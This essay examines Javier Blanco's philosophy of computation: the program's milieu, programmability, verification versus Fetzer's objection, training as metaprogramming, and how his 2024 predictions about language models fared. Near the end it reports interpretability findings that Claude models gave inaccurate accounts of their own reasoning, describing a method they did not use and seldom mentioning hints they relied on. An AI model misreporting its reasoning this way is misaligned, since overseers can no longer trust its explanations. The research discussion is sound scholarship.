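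Blanco and Berti take their idea of a program's surroundings from Gilbert Simondon, a French philosopher of technology who wrote in the 1950s. He used "associated milieu" for the environment that a technical object partly creates and needs in order to work. In one of his examples, the water that drives a turbine also cools its generator. A program's milieu consists largely of other programs, each with its own milieu.

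Blanco also revises Simondon's account of how technical objects improve. For Simondon, a technical object becomes more "concrete" as its parts take on several functions, like the water in the turbine. Programmers usually try to give each part of a program a single job, so that they can understand the program and find errors. Blanco therefore thinks software needs its own theory of improvement. He also points out that the EDVAC and a Mac Pro share no components, but belong to the same technical lineage if we describe both as ways of manipulating bits.

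### A music box and a player piano

The 2011 definition of realisation leaves out a system's internal states. Yet in his 2024 summary, Blanco says that neither effectiveness nor programmability is "extensional", meaning that a system with either property can sometimes behave exactly like one without it. If so, it isn't obvious how a definition based on behaviour could identify which systems compute.

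Suppose a music box with a fixed cylinder and a player piano, which reads its music from a punched paper roll, play the same tune. Nobody can tell from the notes which one is programmable. But if someone changes the roll, the piano plays something else, while the music box has only one tune. The 2011 definition can therefore distinguish them without anyone looking inside, because it covers every roll and not just one performance. The two accounts agree on programmability if the later one is about behaviour on particular occasions, as Blanco's phrase "in some cases" suggests.

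Effectiveness is more difficult. If the piano's mechanism breaks, a musician could hide behind it, watch the roll and play the notes. If the musician turns each hole into a note by rule, the process is still effective. But the musician might instead recognise each piece from its opening and play the rest from memory, with an artist's judgement. If the language consists of the rolls in the maker's catalogue and the musician knows them all perfectly, the right notes follow every roll, so by the 2011 definition this system realises the same interpreter as a working piano. By the later account, it doesn't compute, because the process depends on insight.

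Punching an extra hole in a roll could expose the musician, since a working piano would play the extra note. The definition doesn't cover the altered roll, which isn't in the catalogue. The later requirement of a causal link does cover it, because in a working piano each hole causes a note.

It is better to treat the later account as a correction of the 2011 definition. The two would be consistent if the 2011 definition stated only a necessary condition, and the later account added that the behaviour must come about mechanically. But according to the 2011 paper, any system that meets its definition "effectively computes" the behaviour (in translation), which seems to treat the condition as sufficient. Under the later account, an observer must find out something about what causes what inside a system to know whether it computes.

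Huvelle (2023), in *Distinguir un mecanismo programable de uno proto-programable*, sets a stricter test for programmability. One of his examples is a boat with four mechanical musicians, built by the inventor al-Jazari in the twelfth century. It worked much like a music box, and its owner could rearrange the parts that set the rhythm and the tune. Huvelle calls it "proto-programmable", partly because it had no code for writing tunes down. He also requires a programmable mechanism to store data and instructions together, where it can access both by itself. The player piano and the Mark I don't meet this requirement. Neither do many chips in household appliances, which have separate memories for program and data, even though engineers program them every day. Shared memory makes it easier for programs to change other programs, but Blanco and García's definition rightly doesn't require it.

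### What the physical machine contributes

The console that runs Pong is now software on a phone, and the phone could in turn be software on a larger computer. Blanco and Berti say that a physical inscription is always necessary, but that such a chain can be extended indefinitely before the digital is anchored in one.

A stack of emulators must still end in something physical. A hundred emulators, each written to run the one above it, are only texts until a machine or a person carries out the instructions of the lowest. This physical layer makes the whole stack effective because it turns the texts into events. The layers above it determine which languages the system can read and what it does with them.

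The bottom layer also limits the speed and memory of everything above it. If each emulator takes ten steps to carry out one step of the program above it, a stack of three emulators needs 1,000 hardware steps for a single step at the top. Every layer also uses some of the same finite memory. If a stray particle flips a bit in a chip, the program its author wrote hasn't changed, but the copy in the machine may now do something else.

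The German media theorist Friedrich Kittler argued in his 1995 essay "There Is No Software" that everything a program does comes down to differences in voltage. Blanco and Berti reverse his title in their own, which translates as "There is no hardware without software". They hold that hardware and software each exist as such only in relation to the other, and that software has a certain priority.

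The dependence isn't quite mutual, however. A program needs some physical system to run, but a circuit conducts electricity even if nobody ever writes a program for it. Blanco and Berti's title is still true of the circuit as hardware, because it counts as hardware only as part of something that runs programs.

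## What can be proved about programs, and whether trained networks count as programs

In *Cognición computacional*, Blanco argues that programmers, who write the texts that interpreters run, should have both a text that works and "good arguments for why it solves the proposed problem" (in translation). The idea comes from Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist who taught at Eindhoven before Blanco studied there. Dijkstra used "computing" to mean symbol manipulation by machines and "programming" to mean symbol manipulation by people, and thought that computing science would always be about the interplay between the two. Blanco adopts this definition in *Los modos de existencia de los objetos computacionales*.

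Dijkstra preferred to think of a program as an abstract symbol manipulator that becomes concrete when someone adds a computer. People usually start from the computer, as a general symbol processor that becomes a specific one when someone loads a program. With Dijkstra's approach, a programmer can do most of the work before touching a machine, and Blanco remarks that Dijkstra's main tool for building programs was his pen. In *Sobre la crueldad de verdaderamente enseñar ciencias de la computación*, the Spanish version of a 1988 talk, Dijkstra called computers a radical novelty and observed that people usually plan for tomorrow in yesterday's vocabulary.

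### An argument for a loop

The following Python code adds up the n whole numbers in a list called a. Positions in a Python list start at zero, so a[0] is the first number.

```python
s = 0
i = 0
while i < n:
    s = s + a[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The specification is that the loop stops and that s is then the sum of all n numbers. To prove this, we need an invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches the `while` line. Here it is "i is between 0 and n, and s is the sum of the first i numbers". For the list 4, 7, 2 the values are:

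| Times round the loop | i | s | Sum of the first i numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 11 | 4 + 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 13 | 4 + 7 + 2 |

Unlike the table, which covers one list, the proof covers every list. At the start i and s are both 0, and the sum of no numbers is 0, so the invariant holds. Suppose it holds at some point and i is less than n. The program adds the next number, a[i], to s, which makes s the sum of the first i + 1 numbers. It then adds one to i, so the invariant holds again. The loop stops only when i is no longer less than n. Since i never exceeds n, i then equals n, so s is the sum of the whole list. The loop does stop, because n − i goes down by one each time and cannot go below zero.

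According to Serna's *Edsger Wybe Dijkstra* (2009), the prevailing view in the 1970s was that people should write a program first and then prove it correct. Dijkstra found such proofs long and awkward, and developed the program and the proof together. In this example, he would have started with the invariant. For the invariant to stay true when i increases by one, s must increase by a[i], which gives the first line inside the loop.

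Suppose a programmer writes `while i < n - 1` by mistake. The program leaves out the last number, but a test with the list 5, 0 still gives the right answer. The proof would fail at its last step, because i stops at n − 1. Dijkstra said that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* compares this with Karl Popper's view that experiments can refute a scientific theory but cannot prove it.

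### What a proof guarantees about a machine

In 1988 the American philosopher James Fetzer objected that a proof can establish the properties of an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but not those of a program that makes a physical machine do things. He concluded that it was "not even a theoretical possibility" for verification to guarantee a program's performance with complete reliability.

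Diller examines the argument closely in *Hacia un marco ontológico y epistemológico para una metodología de la verificación*. Fetzer distinguished four things that people call a program: an algorithm, an encoding of it, an encoding that a compiler can translate, and an encoding that a machine can also execute. Proofs about an algorithm or its bare encoding are "absolute", because their axioms are true by definition. Proofs about the other two are only "relative", because they need premises about how physical things behave, and those premises may be false.

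Fetzer was arguing against the British computer scientist Tony Hoare, who wrote in 1969 that people could in principle deduce all the consequences of running a program from its text. But Hoare was more careful elsewhere in the same paper, where he wrote that once people have proved the program, its compiler and the hardware correct, confidence in the results is "limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

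This suggests replying to Fetzer that the proof is conditional. If a machine realises the interpreter for Python, then running the loop on it will leave the sum in s. We can prove this mathematically, but only evidence about the machine can establish that it realises the interpreter.

Engineers can also prove part of the condition. Diller's example is CompCert, a compiler for a subset of the language C. Its developers used Coq to prove that whenever the compiler produces a translation, any error-free behaviour of the translation is also a behaviour of the original program. The compiler translates programs in 14 steps, by way of eight languages, so the proof rules out many possible mistakes. Engineers can verify a processor's design in a similar way if they treat its circuits as handling bits, but they still need evidence that the silicon behaves as the design requires.

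The proof also depends on which interpreter the programmer has in mind. Python's whole numbers can grow until the memory is full, but Java's standard ones stop at 2,147,483,647. If the same loop in Java added 1 to that number, it would get −2,147,483,648. The hardware would be working correctly, but the proof would not apply because it assumed whole numbers without that limit.

Diller argues that Fetzer's objection is as weak against proofs as it is against testing, which others recommend instead. A tester also has to generalise from a few runs to all the others. Diller thinks a bigger problem is that the specification may be wrong. For example, a shop's program might add up a list of prices correctly when the customer wanted the total with tax.

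Fetzer was right that no proof guarantees what a machine will do. egdaylight, a blogger who defends a similar position, says that people can prove properties only of a mathematical model of the running system, but agrees that such proofs can be very useful in practice. The two sides therefore disagree about little except how far to trust the model.

The reply given here is Hoare's and Diller's. Blanco and García presented a paper on the dispute, "A Categorial Mistake in the Formal Verification Debate", in 2008. The syllabus of the FAMAF course lists it with Fetzer's article. Diller cites the paper for the point about specifications, among others. In his two 2024 articles, Blanco asks programmers for a justification but does not discuss Fetzer's objection.

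### Training as metaprogramming

Programs are also data, so a program can take other programs as input or produce them. Blanco calls a program that does either a metaprogram, so compilers and operating systems count. He describes machine learning as a fairly unsophisticated use of metaprogramming. A training program takes a large set of examples and produces another program, often a neural network, whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights.

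Suppose the examples are lists of three whole numbers with their sums. The training program starts with three arbitrary weights, multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results. It compares this total with the correct sum, changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, and goes on to the next list. After many rounds the weights might be 0.999, 1.001 and 1.000. Nobody wrote these numbers, but they are a program by Blanco's 2011 definition, because they encode a behaviour for the software that multiplies and adds.

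CompCert's developers could prove that the compiler's output behaves as the original program specifies. A network is trained from examples, so there is no original program to compare it with. Diller points out that people can still verify the training algorithm or check that the network's software works as designed. Neither check shows that the network has learned the right thing.

In 2008, the Swedish computer scientist Lars-Erik Janlert doubted whether trained networks are programs. Blanco reports Janlert's view that a program should cause a process, describe that process, and come with reasons to trust it. A trained network causes the process, but its description is hard to understand. The reasons are usually missing, and Blanco adds that they are impossible to construct. Janlert calls this way of making software "dark programming". Blanco still calls trained networks programs, although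 their makers can't supply the argument that, in his view, a programmer should give.

"Impossible" is too strong, however. With the three weights above and whole numbers between −100 and 100, the error is at most 0.2, so rounding always gives the exact sum. The same arithmetic shows that the network fails for 1000, −1000 and 0, where it gives −2 instead of 0.

In "Reluplex" (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues also proved several properties of larger networks, each with 300 artificial neurons, for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They could do this because engineers could state exactly what advice the system should give in certain situations. Nobody can write such a specification for recognising a face, which is a large part of why developers use examples instead. Even if every weight in a face-recognition network were easy to read, there would be no specification to check the network against.

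### Classifiers and algorithms in general

Blanco accuses many critics of technology of a fallacy of composition, the mistake of attributing to a whole what is true only of a part. They find that trained classifiers are opaque, biased or reproduce the past, and conclude that algorithms in general are like this. But a loop that adds up a list is also an algorithm, and anyone can read it and it has learned nothing from past data.

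His main example is "algorithmic governmentality", a term Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns use for governing people by collecting data and predicting behaviour. Blanco finds the concept useful but the name too broad. He says a precise name would be "governmentality based on machine learning in the Capitalocene" (in translation), where "Capitalocene" means the age of capitalism. He worries that the broader name makes the present arrangements look inevitable, so people stop looking for better ones.

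The critics could answer that in everyday speech "algorithm" now often means a trained system, so they are not generalising. Bias is also not unique to machine learning. If a bank's programmer writes a rule that deducts points for certain postcodes, the program is biased without any training. But anyone who can see the code can find that rule and delete it, which is much harder with a bias spread across millions of weights.

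Blanco also describes a version of the fallacy within machine learning: assuming that any future system will share the traits of today's systems. To show how varied the technology is, he mentions programs that play Go and others that predict how proteins fold. His own predictions from the same year are open to this criticism.

### The predictions of 2024

Blanco describes a language model as a system that produces probable text about the subject of the user's prompt. In the lecture published by Blanco and Ruiz, he says it makes no sense to accuse such a model of lying or "hallucinating", because it only produces random text on a topic.

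In *Cognición computacional* (July 2024), Blanco concluded from this that such systems would never produce great novelties, and that nothing intrinsic would ever distinguish their true statements from their false ones. He thought they were unlikely to write programs with anything interestingly new in them, and so unlikely to improve themselves, especially as a network has no comprehensible code of its own to work on. These limits would remain, he added, unless there was "some new conceptual leap" (in translation). Some other kind of program might still improve itself, as Turing had supposed in 1947.

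The prediction about novelty has failed in mathematics. In "AlphaEvolve" (2025), Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a system in which language models propose changes to programs, another program scores the results, and the best versions go on to the next round. On more than 50 open problems, the system matched the best known answer in about three quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (grids) of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49.

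Self-improvement is less clear-cut. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of their research, though people still direct the work. Blanco's argument from incomprehensible code overlooks that a model can help produce a better model without reading its own weights, by improving the training program, which is ordinary code. AlphaEvolve, which runs on Google's Gemini models, cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent by speeding up one step. Blanco had himself cited von Neumann's demonstration that machines can build machines more complex than themselves, in *Pensar y calcular* (2014).

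Blanco might say that the conceptual leap has happened. Since 2024, developers have increasingly trained language models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model makes many attempts, a program checks them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely, instead of rewarding text merely for being probable. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this method had raised one model's score on a hard American school mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

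But reinforcement learning was not new in 2024. DeepMind's AlphaGo had used it by 2016, when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The training also still produces a network of weights. Blanco hopes for new foundations that would make systems less opaque and give them access to their own code, and the new method does neither. If any important improvement counted as a leap, his prediction could hardly have failed. It is more natural to see the method as a development of the technology he was writing about, which means that his prediction was wrong.

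The weak step in Blanco's argument was inferring a lack of novelty from random production. Evolution also works on random variation, and it produces new things because selection keeps what works. Blanco could have anticipated this objection, since his other 2024 article discusses Daniel Dennett's Darwinian reading of Turing, in which intelligence can emerge from mechanical calculation.

Blanco also sets aside the question of existential risk from AI, which he thinks rests on mistaken assumptions. He says that current systems have no human desires or emotions, but this does not rule out the risk, because a system without either could still do great harm in pursuing a goal.

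### Opaque networks and checkable results

People can check what a network writes without understanding the network. "Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning" (2025), by Thomas Hubert and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaProof writes its proofs for Lean, a program that, like Coq, checks every step of a proof by fixed rules. The result of the check does not depend on whether a person, a network or a random process wrote the text.

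An external criterion of truth is enough for a proof or a program, although Blanco was looking for an intrinsic one. A network can write the loop for adding up a list together with its invariant, and a checker can confirm that the argument works. The program then comes with the kind of justification that nobody can give for the network itself. Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement expresses the intended question, which is Diller's problem of specifications again. For the Olympiad, people translated the problems into Lean by hand.

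This makes Dijkstra's division of labour somewhat harder to maintain, because machines now do much of the symbol manipulation that he called programming. Blanco's version fits better, because he says that people and metaprograms have shared the work since Grace Hopper's time. He criticises Dijkstra for taking programming tools for granted.

Blanco wrote that even the people who program neural networks cannot recognise how the networks represent data, but researchers can now recognise some of these representations. In "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimates the approximate sum while another computes the last digit, 5, and together they give 95. But when the model was asked how it had added the numbers, its answer described the method taught in schools, with a carried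 1. The researchers' technique gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

In "Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models in which most of the weights are zero. They could then trace complete mechanisms for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. These models are far less capable than leading models.

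The reasoning that a model writes out before it answers can be misleading, even if it looks like the readable description that Janlert wanted. In "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time on average. Blanco's claim of opacity is therefore still mostly right for large networks, though researchers have made more progress than his wording allowed for.

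Blanco called a language model's output random text, but in the same lecture he said that algorithms seem likely to exceed every human mental process eventually. These views are compatible because the forecast covers everything programs might do, while the limits he described apply to one way of making programs. Inferring the limits of all algorithms from those of language models would be the fallacy of composition, which he warns against. The forecast has begun to come true in mathematics, through systems developed from the ones he thought would never produce great novelties.
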